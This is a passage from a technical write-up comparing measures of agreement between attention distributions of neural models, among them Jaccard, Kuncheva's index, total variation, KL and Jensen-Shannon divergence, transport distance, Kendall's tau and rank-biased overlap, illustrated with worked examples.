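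The triangle inequality is useful when there are many retrained models. If every model's top set is within 0.2 of one reference model's, no two of them can be more than 0.4 apart. This bound applies only to the top sets, not to the full attention distributions. Models A and B have a Jaccard distance of 0 at k = 5, although the total variation distance between their full distributions is 0.40.

For sets of equal size, 1 minus the overlap rate also obeys the triangle inequality. The fixed-share method can produce sets of different sizes. The usual extension of the overlap rate to such sets is the Dice similarity, which is twice the number of shared tokens divided by the sum of the two set sizes. The distance defined as 1 minus the Dice similarity can violate the triangle inequality. For example, {brilliant} and {moving} are 1 apart, but each is 1/3 away from {brilliant, moving}, so the path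 through that set has a length of only 2/3.

### Correcting for chance

Statisticians met the same problem in feature selection, where a procedure picks a few useful variables from a large dataset and may pick different ones when someone reruns it. Kuncheva argued that a consistency score should be high only if the overlap exceeds what chance would produce. Her index has the form

(observed overlap − expected overlap) / (maximum overlap − expected overlap)

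The expected overlap is k²/n and the maximum is k. Dividing the numerator and denominator by k gives (o − p)/(1 − p), where o is the overlap rate and p is again k/n. The index is 1 for identical sets, averages 0 for random ones, and is negative when two sets share fewer tokens than expected by chance. In Kuncheva's worked example, two top-3 sets from ten features share two members, so the index is 11/21, or 0.52. Models A and B have the same counts at k = 3, so their index is also 0.52.

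The correction makes the most difference for large sets. The top-9 sets in Kuncheva's pair of rankings share eight features, the fewest that two sets of nine from ten features can share. Their Jaccard distance is only 0.20, but the corrected index is −0.11. She also generated ten random rankings and compared every pair. The corrected index stayed near zero at every k, while Jaccard similarity rose with set size.

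Nogueira and colleagues turned this kind of argument into five requirements for a stability measure. The measure should work for sets of any size, increase as the sets overlap more, have fixed limits, reach its maximum only when all the sets are identical, and have a constant average when the sets are random. None of the 15 published measures they checked met all five. Jaccard failed only the last, and Kuncheva's index failed the first because it needs sets of equal size.

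Their own measure compares any number of models at once. For a text of n tokens and M models, let fₜ be the share of models that have token t in their top set. The measure is

Φ = 1 − [(1/n) Σₜ sₜ²] / [(k̄/n)(1 − k̄/n)], with sₜ² = M/(M − 1) · fₜ(1 − fₜ)

where k̄ is the average size of the top sets. A token that every model selects, or that none does, adds nothing to the sum. A token that half the models select adds the most. At k = 3 in the running example, only "film" and "work" divide the models. Each has a variance sₜ² of 0.5, so the average over ten tokens is 0.1, the denominator is 0.21, and Φ is 0.52. This matches Kuncheva's index, as it always does when the sets have equal sizes.

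Nogueira and colleagues also derive confidence intervals and a test for whether two procedures differ in stability, which is an advantage over averaging pairwise distances. They borrow a scale from research on agreement between human raters, on which values below 0.40 are poor and values above 0.75 are excellent. For top-20% sets, those limits correspond to Jaccard distances of about 0.65 and 0.33. The limits are conventions and are not based on any property of attention.

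The correction is not exact for a few sets of different sizes. Nogueira and colleagues illustrate their proof with two random sets drawn from three features, one containing one feature and the other containing two. Averaging Φ over all nine combinations gives −0.11, whereas their fifth property requires 0. The error shrinks as the number of models grows, but it matters when comparing only two models by the fixed-share method.

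### When plain Jaccard is enough

There is less need for a chance-corrected measure when every comparison uses the same texts and the same k. For a given k and text length, Jaccard similarity, the overlap rate and Kuncheva's index all increase with the number of shared tokens, so they rank pairs of models on any one text in the same order. A researcher comparing the stability of heat maps from two training methods can therefore use the plain Jaccard distance and report the chance level beside it. Taking the top K per cent of tokens also keeps the chance level nearly constant across texts, unless they are very short.

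Distances need correcting when their chance levels differ. With k fixed at 4, unrelated models would have an average distance of 0.64 on texts of 8 tokens and 0.99 on texts of 200 tokens. Uncorrected distances would therefore make attention look more stable on the shorter texts, even though the models are unrelated on both. For the same reason, increasing k on a single text makes attention look more stable.

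Even with k and text length fixed, Jaccard distance and overlap rate can rank two training methods differently when averaged over several texts. Suppose one method produces pairs of models that share two of their top four tokens on every text, and another produces pairs that share all four on 45% of texts and none on the rest. The first method has the higher average overlap rate (0.50 against 0.45) and the higher average Kuncheva's index, but the second has the lower average Jaccard distance (0.55 against 0.67). A histogram of the number of shared tokens per text would show the difference between the methods directly.

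## Distances computed on the full weights

At k = 5, Models A and B have the same top words and a Jaccard distance of 0, although Model A puts more than three times as much weight on "brilliant" as Model B. Distances computed on the full weights reflect that difference, and they require no choice of k and no rule for ties. But the many formulas for these distances give very different numbers for the same two heat maps.

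In the table, pₜ and qₜ are the weights that two models put on token t, m is the average of the two distributions, and every sum is over all tokens. "Metric" means the same as it does for Jaccard distance.

| Measure | Formula | Range | Symmetric | Metric | Models A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance (TVD) | ½ Σ abs(pₜ − qₜ) | 0 to 1 | yes | yes | 0.40 |
| Weighted Jaccard distance | 1 − Σ min(pₜ, qₜ) / Σ max(pₜ, qₜ) | 0 to 1 | yes | yes | 0.571 |
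| KL divergence | Σ pₜ ln(pₜ/qₜ) | 0 to ∞ | no | no | 0.440 from A to B, 0.427 from B to A |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) | ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m) | 0 to 0.693 | yes | no, but its square root is | 0.103 |
| Hellinger distance | √(1 − Σ √(pₜqₜ)) | 0 to 1 | yes | yes | 0.325 |
| Cosine similarity | Σ pₜqₜ / (√Σpₜ² · √Σqₜ²) | 0 to 1 | yes | no | 0.64 |
| Euclidean distance | √Σ(pₜ − qₜ)² | 0 to 1.41 | yes | yes | 0.458 |

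Different formulas give distances from 0.103 to 0.571 for the same pair of heat maps, so a reported distance means little if the reader doesn't know which formula produced it.

### Total variation distance

Both models' weights sum to 1, so if one model puts more weight than the other on some words, it must put equally less on the rest. Model A puts 0.40 more weight than Model B on "film" and "brilliant" combined, and 0.40 less in total on "moving" and "work". Adding up the absolute differences counts this 0.40 twice, so the formula halves the sum. The models have the remaining 0.60 in common.

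TVD is also the largest difference between the total weights two models give to any one set of tokens. This equivalent definition, from Gibbs and Su's *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (2002), is easier to interpret. Model A puts a total of 0.60 on "film" and "brilliant", and Model B puts 0.20 on them. No other set of words has a larger gap, so the TVD is 0.40. If two models had a TVD of 0.05, the total weights they give to any phrase in the text could differ by at most 0.05.

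TVD also limits how much a difference in weights can change a head's output. If Models A and B had the same value for each token, all between 0 and 1, their weighted sums could differ by at most 0.40. Separately trained models have different values, so this limit applies only to swapping weights within a single model.

The same TVD can result from one large difference or many small ones. Gibbs and Su compare two distributions with a uniform one that puts 0.1 on each of ten points. The first puts 0.6 on one point and 0.1 on each of four others, and the second puts 0.2 on each of five points. Both have a TVD of 0.5 from the uniform distribution, but their KL divergences from it are 1.075 and 0.693.

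### Weighted Jaccard distance adds nothing on a single pair

The weighted Jaccard distance keeps the idea of intersection over union, with the smaller of the two weights at each token as the intersection and the larger as the union. It is TVD on another scale, though it may look like a compromise between top-k Jaccard and TVD.

The proof takes two lines. At each token, the minimum and the maximum add up to pₜ + qₜ, so over all tokens Σ min + Σ max = 2. The maximum minus the minimum is the absolute difference, so Σ max − Σ min = 2·TVD. Solving these gives Σ min = 1 − TVD and Σ max = 1 + TVD, and therefore

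weighted Jaccard distance = 1 − (1 − TVD)/(1 + TVD) = 2·TVD/(1 + TVD)

For Models A and B this is 0.80/1.40, or 0.571. The formula's value increases with TVD, so the two measures rank any set of pairs in the same order, and reporting both for one pair is redundant.

Average TVD and average weighted Jaccard distance can rank training methods differently because the relationship between the two distances is not linear. Suppose one training method gives pairs of models with a TVD of 0.40 on every text, and another gives a TVD of 0 on half the texts and 0.90 on the rest. The first method has the lower average TVD (0.40 against 0.45), but the second has the lower average weighted Jaccard distance (0.47 against 0.57). The weighted Jaccard distance rises more slowly as TVD increases, so its average is lower when the disagreement is concentrated in fewer texts than when the same total TVD is spread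 evenly.

In *Maximally Consistent Sampling and the Jaccard Index of Probability Distributions*, Moulton and Jiang (2018) state the same identity and make two objections to the weighted Jaccard measure. One is that it does not reduce to ordinary Jaccard similarity when the supports differ in size. If one model spreads its weight evenly over four tokens and the other evenly over two of those four, the ordinary Jaccard similarity of the two sets is 0.50, but the weighted version is 0.33.

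Their other objection applies equally to TVD. Consider two pairs of distributions:

- weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 against 0.4, 0.4, 0 and 0.2
- weights of 0.6 and 0.4 against 0.4 and 0.6

Both pairs have a TVD of 0.20 and a weighted Jaccard distance of 0.33. In the upper pair, each model attends to a token that has zero weight in the other. In the lower pair, both models attend to both tokens but in different proportions, which seems a milder disagreement.

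Moulton and Jiang propose a different generalisation, which *ProbMinHash* (2019) calls the probability Jaccard similarity:

Σᵢ 1 / Σⱼ max(pⱼ/pᵢ, qⱼ/qᵢ)

The outer sum covers only the tokens that have weight in both models. One minus this similarity is a metric. This distance is 0.33 for the upper pair and 0.20 for the lower pair, so it does separate them. For Models A and B it is 0.455. It is never less than the TVD (0.40 here) or greater than the weighted Jaccard distance (0.571 here).

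### KL divergence and the problem of zeros

KL divergence takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' weights at each token, then averages these logarithms using the weights of the model named first. It therefore depends on relative differences. A token with a weight of 0.02 in one model and 0.0002 in the other has a ratio of 100 but adds only about 0.01 to the TVD.

The divergences in the two directions happen to be close for Models A and B, but one can be finite while the other is infinite. Suppose one model puts all its weight on "brilliant" and another splits its weight evenly between "brilliant" and "moving". The divergence from the one-word model to the two-word model is ln 2, or 0.693. In the other direction it is infinite, because the term for "moving" is 0.5·ln(0.5/0).

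In theory, softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, but the 16-bit format float16 rounds any weight below about 0.00000003 to zero. Functions such as entmax produce exact zeros by design, as do systems that keep only some of the tokens to save computation. Fan and Tan (2026), in *On the Trade-off Between Information Loss and Generalization in Sparse Attention*, point out that the divergence between full attention and such a shortened version can be infinite. If we removed Model A's five function words, which have a total weight of 0.10, and rescaled the rest, the divergence from the full version to the shortened one would be infinite. In the other direction, it would be −ln 0.90, or about 0.105.

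The usual remedy is smoothing: add a small constant to every weight and rescale the weights to sum to 1. This makes the divergence finite, but the constant then has a large effect on the result. Suppose Model B ignored "film" completely and put the missing 0.05 on "moving", which would then have 0.50. The TVD from Model A would be 0.45. The KL divergence from Model A to this altered Model B would depend on the constant added to the altered model:

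| Constant added to each weight | KL divergence from Model A |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.59 |
| 0.001 | 0.81 |
| one millionth | 1.50 |
| one billionth | 2.19 |
| one trillionth | 2.88 |

Dividing the constant by 1,000 raises the divergence by about 0.69, which is Model A's weight on "film" (0.10) times ln 1,000. Programmers often choose such constants only to prevent an error, and may not mention them in a paper.

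A larger constant isn't safe either, because its effect grows with the length of the text. The average anaemia discharge summary has 2,188 tokens, so adding 0.001 to each token's weight adds 2.19 in total. After rescaling, more than two-thirds of the smoothed distribution would come from the constant rather than the model.

A small KL divergence still limits the TVD. Gibbs and Su give the inequality 2·TVD² ≤ KL, so Models A and B, with a KL divergence of 0.427, have a TVD of at most 0.46. But the TVD can be small even when the KL divergence is large. If one model gives a weight of 0.01 to a token that gets zero weight from the other, and their remaining weights are in the same proportions, the KL divergence is infinite in one direction and the TVD is 0.01.

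### Jensen-Shannon divergence

JSD avoids the problem by comparing each model's weights with the average of the two. *Metrization of powers of the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (2023) points out that the average is nonzero wherever either model's weight is, so no term divides by zero. The average is also at least half of either model's weight, so the ratio inside the logarithm is at most 2 and JSD cannot exceed ln 2. JSD reaches this limit only if no token gets weight from both models.

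JSD also equals the entropy of the average distribution minus the average of the two entropies. For Models A and B, that is 1.726 − (1.589 + 1.657)/2, or 0.103. Mixing two heat maps adds entropy only if they differ, because the mixture then spreads the weight more widely. Moulton and Jiang describe JSD as the information lost when a single equal mixture replaces both distributions.

The base of the logarithm needs to be stated with any JSD value because it changes the scale. Kim and Lee (2019), in *Learning Dynamics of Attention*, use base 2, which gives a maximum of 1 and a value of 0.148 for Models A and B. A JSD of 0.5 is half the maximum in base 2 but 72% of it in natural logarithms. Jain and Wallace use JSD for differences between attention distributions and TVD for differences between predictions, so their two sets of numbers are not on a common scale.

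JSD itself is not a metric, because it violates the triangle inequality. Suppose one model puts all its weight on "brilliant", a second puts all its weight on "moving", and a third splits its weight evenly between them. The JSD between the first two is 0.693, but each is only 0.216 from the third, so going through the third model gives a total of 0.432, less than the direct distance. For small changes, JSD grows with the square of the change, so halving a step cuts its JSD to about a quarter, and two half-steps add up to about half the JSD of the full step.

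Taking the square root corrects this. In the example, the direct distance becomes 0.833, shorter than the path through the middle at 0.929. The manual of the data-analysis library *ELKI* (2019) credits the general proof to Endres and Schindelin. TVD, KL divergence, JSD and the square of the Hellinger distance are all f-divergences. *Monoparametric family of metrics derived from classical Jensen-Shannon divergence* (2017) cites a proof that TVD is the only f-divergence that is itself a metric.

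JSD doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, which can affect results that sum JSDs. Kim and Lee studied a network that answers questions about images by attending to parts of the question in several steps. They summed the JSD between successive steps to measure how much the network's attention shifted. With four steps, the total averaged 2.06 for the standard network and 1.62 for a version designed to shift its attention gradually. Some of that gap could come from the formula, since moving gradually from one word to another gives a lower sum of JSDs than moving there in one step. Summing the square roots of the JSDs would remove this advantage.

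### What JSD implies about TVD, and the reverse

TVD and JSD are the two measures that comparisons of attention distributions most need to convert between, and each sets limits on the other:

TVD²/2 ≤ JSD ≤ ln 2 · TVD

To derive both limits, define two numbers for each token. Let wₜ = (pₜ + qₜ)/2 be its average weight, and let uₜ be the absolute difference between pₜ and qₜ divided by their sum. This relative difference is 0 if the models agree on the token and 1 if only one of them gives it any weight. (Leave out tokens that neither model attends to.) Rearranging the definitions gives

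TVD = Σ wₜuₜ

JSD = Σ wₜ g(uₜ), with g(u) = ½[(1 + u) ln(1 + u) + (1 − u) ln(1 − u)]

The average weights sum to 1, so TVD is a weighted average of the relative difference u, and JSD is the same weighted average of g(u). The curve g goes from 0 at u = 0 to ln 2 at u = 1 and bends upwards, so it never rises above the straight line u·ln 2. JSD is therefore at most the average of that line, which is TVD·ln 2.

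For the lower limit, the curve g(u) equals u²/2 + u⁴/12 plus further positive terms, so g(u) ≥ u²/2. JSD is therefore at least half the average of uₜ². An average of squares is never less than the square of the average, so JSD ≥ TVD²/2. Applying the same reasoning to g itself gives a slightly stronger limit, JSD ≥ g(TVD).

The two pairs of distributions with a TVD of 0.20 have the highest and lowest JSD possible at that TVD. The pair in which each model attends to a token that the other ignores has a JSD of 0.139, which is 0.20·ln 2. The pair that divides its weight between the same two tokens has a JSD of 0.020, which is g(0.20). JSD is thus much more sensitive than TVD to a word that only one model attends to. Models A and B give some weight to all the same words, so their JSD of 0.103 is near the bottom of the range possible for a TVD of 0.40 (0.082 to 0.277).

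A reader who finds only a JSD in a paper can use the limits in reverse:

| Reported JSD (natural logarithms) | Lowest possible TVD | Highest possible TVD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

A JSD of 0.60 guarantees that the two distributions have little in common. A JSD of 0.10 is harder to interpret, because it is only 14% of the maximum but as much as 44% of the weight could be on different words. Both limits also hold for averages over many texts, because one is a straight line and the other is a curve that bends upward. A mean JSD of 0.10 therefore implies a mean TVD between 0.14 and 0.44.

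Some papers write these limits differently. *Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2008) and *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) use the full sum of absolute differences, which is twice the TVD, so their lower limit has an 8 where the one above has a 2. Moulton and Jiang give the stronger limits in base 2 but print the inequality in reverse.

### Hellinger, Euclidean and cosine

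The Hellinger distance is the Euclidean distance between the square roots of the weights, divided by √2. The square roots make changes to small weights count for more. A change from 0 to 0.01 adds about 200 times as much to the squared Hellinger distance as a change from 0.50 to 0.51, while TVD counts the two equally. For JSD, the ratio is about 140. The Hellinger distance is a metric and stays finite when some weights are zero, so it is a reasonable alternative to the square root of JSD, which is 0.320 for Models A and B.

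Gibbs and Su define the distance without dividing by √2, which raises the maximum to 1.41 and the value for Models A and B from 0.325 to 0.459. They also note that some authors use the same name for the squared distance, which is not a metric.

Euclidean distance has the opposite emphasis, because squaring the differences makes one large difference count for more than many small ones with the same total. Two models' attention can therefore disagree completely on a long text while the Euclidean distance between them is small. If each model puts all its weight on a single token, and the tokens are different, the distance is 1.41. If each spreads its weight evenly over 100 tokens, with none in common, the distance is only 0.14, although TVD is 1 in both cases.

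Cosine similarity avoids that problem by dividing by the lengths of the two weight vectors, so it is 0 whenever no token receives weight from both models. But the largest shared weights dominate it, as in the example with an attention sink. For Models A and B, "brilliant" and "moving" supply 89% of the sum in the numerator. One minus the cosine similarity, which is 0.36 here, is often used as a distance, but it can violate the triangle inequality. The model with all its weight on "brilliant" is 1 away from the model with all its weight on "moving", but each is 0.29 from the even split, and those two distances add up to only 0.58.

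### Transport distance

Like top-k Jaccard, all the measures so far treat any two different tokens as equally different. Transport distance, also known as Wasserstein distance, takes into account how close the tokens are to each other. Imagine the weights of one model as piles of earth on the words, and rearrange them until they match the other model's weights. Moving an amount of weight γᵢⱼ from token i to token j costs γᵢⱼ·d(i, j), where d(i, j) is the distance between the two tokens. The transport distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

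W = min Σᵢⱼ γᵢⱼ d(i, j)

where the plan must move all of the first model's weights and end with exactly the second model's weights. W is symmetric and a metric as long as d is a metric, and it ranges from 0 to the largest distance between any two tokens.

The formula requires a distance d between tokens. *Distances between probability distributions of different dimensions* (2020) shows that if every token is at distance 1 from every other, the result is TVD. TVD therefore assumes that all tokens are equally far apart, which is simpler than other assumptions but no more neutral.

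The distance d can be the number of positions between two words in the text. Turning Model A's weights into Model B's means moving 0.05 away from "film" and 0.35 away from "brilliant", and adding 0.25 to "moving" and 0.15 to "work". Because the words are in a line, the total is the sum of the weight that crosses each gap between neighbours. The three gaps between "film" and "brilliant" carry 0.05 each, the two between "brilliant" and "moving" carry 0.40 each, and the three between "moving" and "work" carry 0.15 each. The total is 1.40 word positions, so the 0.40 of weight that moves travels 3.5 positions on average.

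The other way is to use differences in meaning, usually calculated from word vectors. As a made-up example, suppose "brilliant" and "moving" were 0.2 apart, "film" and "work" were 0.3 apart, and all other pairs were 1 apart. The plan with the smallest total of weight times distance would move 0.25 from "brilliant" to "moving", 0.05 from "film" to "work" and the last 0.10 from "brilliant" to "work", for a total of 0.165. Most of the disagreement between the two heat maps would then be between words of similar meaning, which matches the impression that both attribute the verdict to praise.

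Measuring the distance between words by position or by meaning can give opposite results. "And" is closer to "brilliant" by position because it is the next word, but "moving" is closer in meaning. In a long review, two occurrences of "brilliant" in different paragraphs would be far apart by position but nearly identical in meaning.

Transport distance based on word position makes sense for checking whether two models attend to the same part of a document. It also makes sense because encoders mix neighbouring words into each hidden state, so a model that attends to "and" may partly be using "brilliant". But this distance can be very small even when two models never attend to the same token. If one model spread its weight evenly over the odd-numbered words of a 100-word text and the other over the even-numbered words, the TVD would be 1 and the transport distance only one position. *Quantitative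 bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) gives a continuous example, in which a density forms waves around the uniform density. As the waves get finer, the transport distance between the two densities shrinks to zero, but the TVD does not.

Comparing words by meaning is the better choice for testing whether two heat maps would give a reader the same reason for a prediction. This tests plausibility more than faithfulness, since the networks may process two similar words differently. The result also depends on where the word vectors come from. Taking them from one of the two models would measure the disagreement by that model's notion of similarity. Vectors learned from which words occur together often place opposites such as "good" and "bad" close together, so the distance can be small even when a sentiment classifier has moved its attention from one to the other and completely changed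 its evidence.

Anyone who reports a transport distance should therefore state d and report the TVD as well. Gibbs and Su show that W lies between the TVD times the smallest distance between two different tokens and the TVD times the largest. With d measured in positions, W for Models A and B must be between 0.40 and 3.60. For a discharge summary of 2,188 tokens, the same TVD would allow W to be anywhere from 0.40 to about 875 positions.

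## Rank correlation and rank-weighted overlap

Total variation distance and similar measures only make sense if both sets of numbers are on the same scale. Two attention distributions are, because each sums to 1. But researchers also compare attention with quantities on other scales, such as how much a prediction changes when they delete a word. Rank measures make this possible because they depend only on how each set of numbers orders the tokens.

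### Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho

To calculate Kendall's tau, take every pair of tokens and check whether the two models put them in the same order. A pair is concordant if the same token has the larger weight in both models, and discordant if the order is reversed. With C concordant pairs, D discordant pairs and n tokens, none of them tied,

τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2]

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. It averages 0 for unrelated rankings of any length, so, unlike Jaccard distance, it needs no correction for chance.

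Spearman's rho is the ordinary linear correlation between the two models' token ranks (Vigna, 2014, *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*). Tied tokens usually share the average of the places they occupy, so the five function words in the running example, which tie for places 6 to 10, would each get rank 8.

The ten tokens in the running example make 45 pairs. The 10 pairs of function words are tied in both models. The 25 pairs of a function word and a content word are all concordant, because every content word has more weight than every function word in both models. Of the 10 pairs of content words, 5 are concordant and 3 are discordant (brilliant–moving, brilliant–work and film–work). The other two are tied in one model only: piece–work in Model A and film–piece in Model B. So C is 30 and D is 3, but tau still depends on how one treats the ties:

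| Treatment of ties | Calculation | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| Tau-a: divide by all pairs | 27/45 | 0.60 |
| Tau-b: divide by the untied pairs | 27/√(34 × 34) | 0.79 |
| Put the earlier word in the text first | (41 − 4)/45 | 0.82 |

Tau-a equals the average tau over all ways of breaking the ties. Individual tie-breaks give values from 0.33 to 0.87. In tau-b, each 34 is the number of pairs that are not tied in one of the models. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, explain that a pair tied in both rankings drops out of tau-b, while a pair tied in only one still counts in the denominator for the other. Breaking ties by position inflates agreement, as it does for top-k sets. Here it adds ten concordant pairs of function words.

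Spearman's rho is 0.91 for the same weights. Both coefficients suggest strong agreement, although the models rank different words first. On the five content words alone, tau-b is only 0.22. Most of the agreement comes from both models ranking words like "brilliant" above words like "of".

### Every pair counts alike

Tau counts a swap between the top two tokens the same as a swap between two tokens with almost no weight. The average film review in the IMDB dataset has 179 tokens, which form 15,931 pairs. Only 45 of these pairs are within the top ten tokens, while in 89% of them both tokens are outside the top ten.

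Suppose two models have the same top ten tokens in the same order, but rank the other 169 in unrelated orders. Tau would average only 0.11, even if the top ten had nearly all the weight. If instead the models ranked the same top ten in reverse order and agreed on everything else, tau would be 0.99.

Vigna found both problems when comparing ways to rank about four million Wikipedia pages. The rankings by number of incoming links and by PageRank, which scores a page by the importance of the pages linking to it, shared 18 of their top 20 pages. But their tau was only 0.75, and it fell to 0.31 among pages with one or two incoming links, where the order was mostly noise. The rankings by closeness and harmonic centrality shared none of their top 20 pages but had a tau of 0.92.

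Correcting for ties does little about this with real attention weights, because softmax rarely gives exactly equal weights. Tau therefore counts a difference between 0.00012 and 0.00011 as a meaningful difference in rank. Rounding the weights first would turn such pairs into ties, but the result would then depend on the rounding precision.

### Attention against other importance scores

Jain and Wallace ran the best-known experiment that uses tau on attention, alongside their search for different attention weights that leave a prediction unchanged. The experiment compares attention with other importance scores inside a single model, so it is relevant to faithfulness rather than stability.

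They gave each word two importance scores. The gradient score is the prediction's sensitivity to a small change in the word, with the attention weights held fixed. The leave-one-out score is the change in the prediction, measured by TVD, after deleting the word. They then computed tau between the attention weights and each score, text by text. The table gives the averages, with a range where the predicted classes differ:

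| Dataset | Average tokens | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 19 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| Posts on baseball and hockey | 115 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| IMDB film reviews | 179 | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 761 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Anaemia discharge summaries | 2,188 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |

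The averaging encoder processes each word separately, so the hidden state at each position contains information about only that word. Jain and Wallace suspect that attention correlates less with importance in the BiLSTM because its hidden states mix information from many words.

They admit that a text may contain many irrelevant words, whose order adds noise and lowers tau. But they doubt that noise explains attention's weak correlations, because it should weaken the correlation between gradient and leave-one-out scores just as much, and that tau was on average about 0.25 higher than the tau between attention and gradients. The averaging encoder's attention also had a tau with leave-one-out scores about 0.375 higher than the BiLSTM's, which they would not expect if noise were the whole problem.

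Both replies assume that the order of unimportant words is about equally noisy in every comparison, but I see a specific reason to doubt this for the averaging encoder.

With the attention weights fixed, the gradient for a word in that model is its attention weight times a factor that depends on the word itself. The attention weight therefore affects how the gradient ranks even the least important words, so some correlation is built in. The replies make it unlikely that noise is the only cause, but they don't show how well attention and the other scores agree on the few words a reader would notice. Jain and Wallace accept that the agreement could be strong for the top k words only. They also say that gradients and leave-one-out scores are not a ground truth, and that how strong the correlation should be is subjective.

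Statistical significance depends heavily on text length, so it doesn't settle that question. For unrelated rankings without ties, about 95% of taus fall within 0.33 of zero on a text of 19 tokens, within 0.10 on 179 tokens and within 0.03 on 2,188. The BiLSTM's attention correlated significantly with gradients in just under 60% of the film-review sentences, where tau averaged about 0.39, and in 99% of the CNN articles, where it averaged only about 0.20. A significant tau on a long text shows only that the two rankings are related to some degree.

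### Kendall's tau for top-k lists

Comparing only the top k tokens removes the noise lower down, but two top-k lists usually contain some different tokens, and ordinary tau needs the same tokens in both. Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003), in *Comparing Top k Lists*, solved this for search results. They take every pair of items that appear in at least one list, and add up these penalties:

| Where the two tokens appear | Penalty |
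|---|---|
| Both tokens in both lists | 1 if the orders differ, otherwise 0 |
| Both in one list, only one of them in the other | 1 if the token missing from one list ranks higher in the list that has both, otherwise 0 |
| Each token in a different list only | 1 |
| Both in one list, neither in the other | q, chosen by the analyst |

A token missing from a list must rank below every token in it, which settles all the cases except the last. Setting q to 0 means assuming that the lists agree unless there is proof that they don't. Setting it to ½ gives the average result if the missing tokens could be in any order. With attention, the analyst knows the order of the tokens below the top k, but using it would bring back the noise that the cutoff removed.

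At k = 3, Model A's list is brilliant, moving, film and Model B's is moving, work, brilliant. The penalties add up to 3 and come from the same three pairs that were discordant before. Two lists with no token in common would have a distance of k² + q·k(k − 1), which is 9 if q is 0 and 12 if q is ½, so the distance between A's and B's lists is a third or a quarter of that value, respectively.

This distance can violate the triangle inequality. The list (brilliant, moving) is 1 away from (brilliant, film), which is 2 away from (film, work), but the direct distance from (brilliant, moving) to (film, work) is 4 + 2q, which is more than the sum of 3. Fagin and colleagues prove that the distance stays within a constant factor of a true metric, so the violations are limited.

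### Rank-biased overlap

The top-k distance still has a sharp cutoff at k. Rank-biased overlap (RBO), from Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, replaces the cutoff with weights that shrink gradually down the list. Let A_d be the overlap rate for the top d tokens. Then

RBO = (1 − p) Σ p^(d−1) A_d

where the sum runs over all depths d = 1, 2, 3 and so on. RBO is a similarity, so 1 means identical rankings. A token shared at the top counts at every depth below it, while one shared further down counts only from there on.

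The analyst must choose the persistence p, a number between 0 and 1. It is the probability that a hypothetical reader, starting at the top of both lists, continues from each token to the next. This reader covers 1/(1 − p) tokens on average, which is 5, 10 and 20 for p = 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95.

The long-review examples show how differently these measures treat the top of the list:

| Measure | Same top ten, other 169 tokens unrelated | Top ten reversed, other 169 identical |
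|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| Jaccard distance, k = 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-10 Kendall distance, q = 0 | 0 | 45 out of 100 |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.51 |

For Models A and B, the overlap is 0 at depth 1, 0.50 at depth 2 and 0.67 at depth 3. Averaging over random ways of breaking the ties gives 0.81 at depth 4, and the overlap reaches 1 at depth 5. RBO then depends on p:

| p | RBO for Models A and B | Average for unrelated rankings of ten tokens | Share of RBO's weight beyond the tenth token |
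|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 90% |

The formula is defined for infinite lists, so software usually extends the overlap at the last depth to all greater depths. For two rankings of a whole text, that overlap is always 1, because both contain every token. At p = 0.99, any two orderings of ten tokens score above 0.90, even if one is the reverse of the other. PyTerrier, a toolkit for search experiments, uses this value of p by default, according to its manual page *Rank Biased Overlap (RBO)*. On short texts, stopping the sum at the last token and dividing by 1 − pⁿ is better. At p = 0.9, this gives 0.67 for Models A and B, compared with an average of 0.46 for unrelated rankings.

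RBO also needs a rule for ties. Corsi and Urbano distinguish tokens that are truly equal, which should share the same rank, from tokens whose order is merely unknown. Exact zeros from entmax are true ties, but weights that look equal only after rounding are not. When the order is unknown, one can average RBO over random orders of the tied tokens, or also correct for the information lost, much as tau-b does. At p = 0.9, the running example scores 0.83 with shared ranks, 0.79 with the average and 0.82 with the correction. In Corsi and Urbano's comparisons, the choice of rule changed RBO by more than 0.01 in about 12% of cases for search rankings with ties, and in about 70% for artificial rankings with more ties.

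Vigna objects that RBO's weights shrink so fast that RBO can't distinguish long rankings well, though he considers them reasonable when only the first few items matter. He proposes a weighted tau, in which each pair of items has its own weight. Weighting each pair by the sum of its two tokens' average attention lowers tau-b for Models A and B from 0.79 to 0.67. Kumar and Vassilvitskii's *Generalized Distances between Rankings* also adds weights for position and for each item's importance.

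### When to compare ranks

Rank measures are most useful when the two sets of scores have different scales, as attention and gradients do. For this reason, researchers also use Spearman's rho to score explanation methods. Ranks are useful for comparing two attention distributions if one is sharper but otherwise similar. For example, tripling the pre-softmax scores 2, 1 and 0 changes the attention weights by a TVD of 0.285 but leaves tau at 1.

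The choice of distance also depends on how a tool displays its explanation. RBO and the top-k Kendall distance suit a list of words in order of importance. Jaccard distance suits a text with the top words highlighted in one colour, because the reader can't see their order. If the shading varies with the weight, a distance on the full weights is closer to what the reader sees.

Ranks are misleading when the weights are nearly equal. If one model gives three words weights of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, and another gives them 0.32, 0.33 and 0.35, tau is −1 but the TVD is only 0.03. Reporting the TVD beside any rank measure would reveal such cases.

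## How the measures behave on sparse and dense attention

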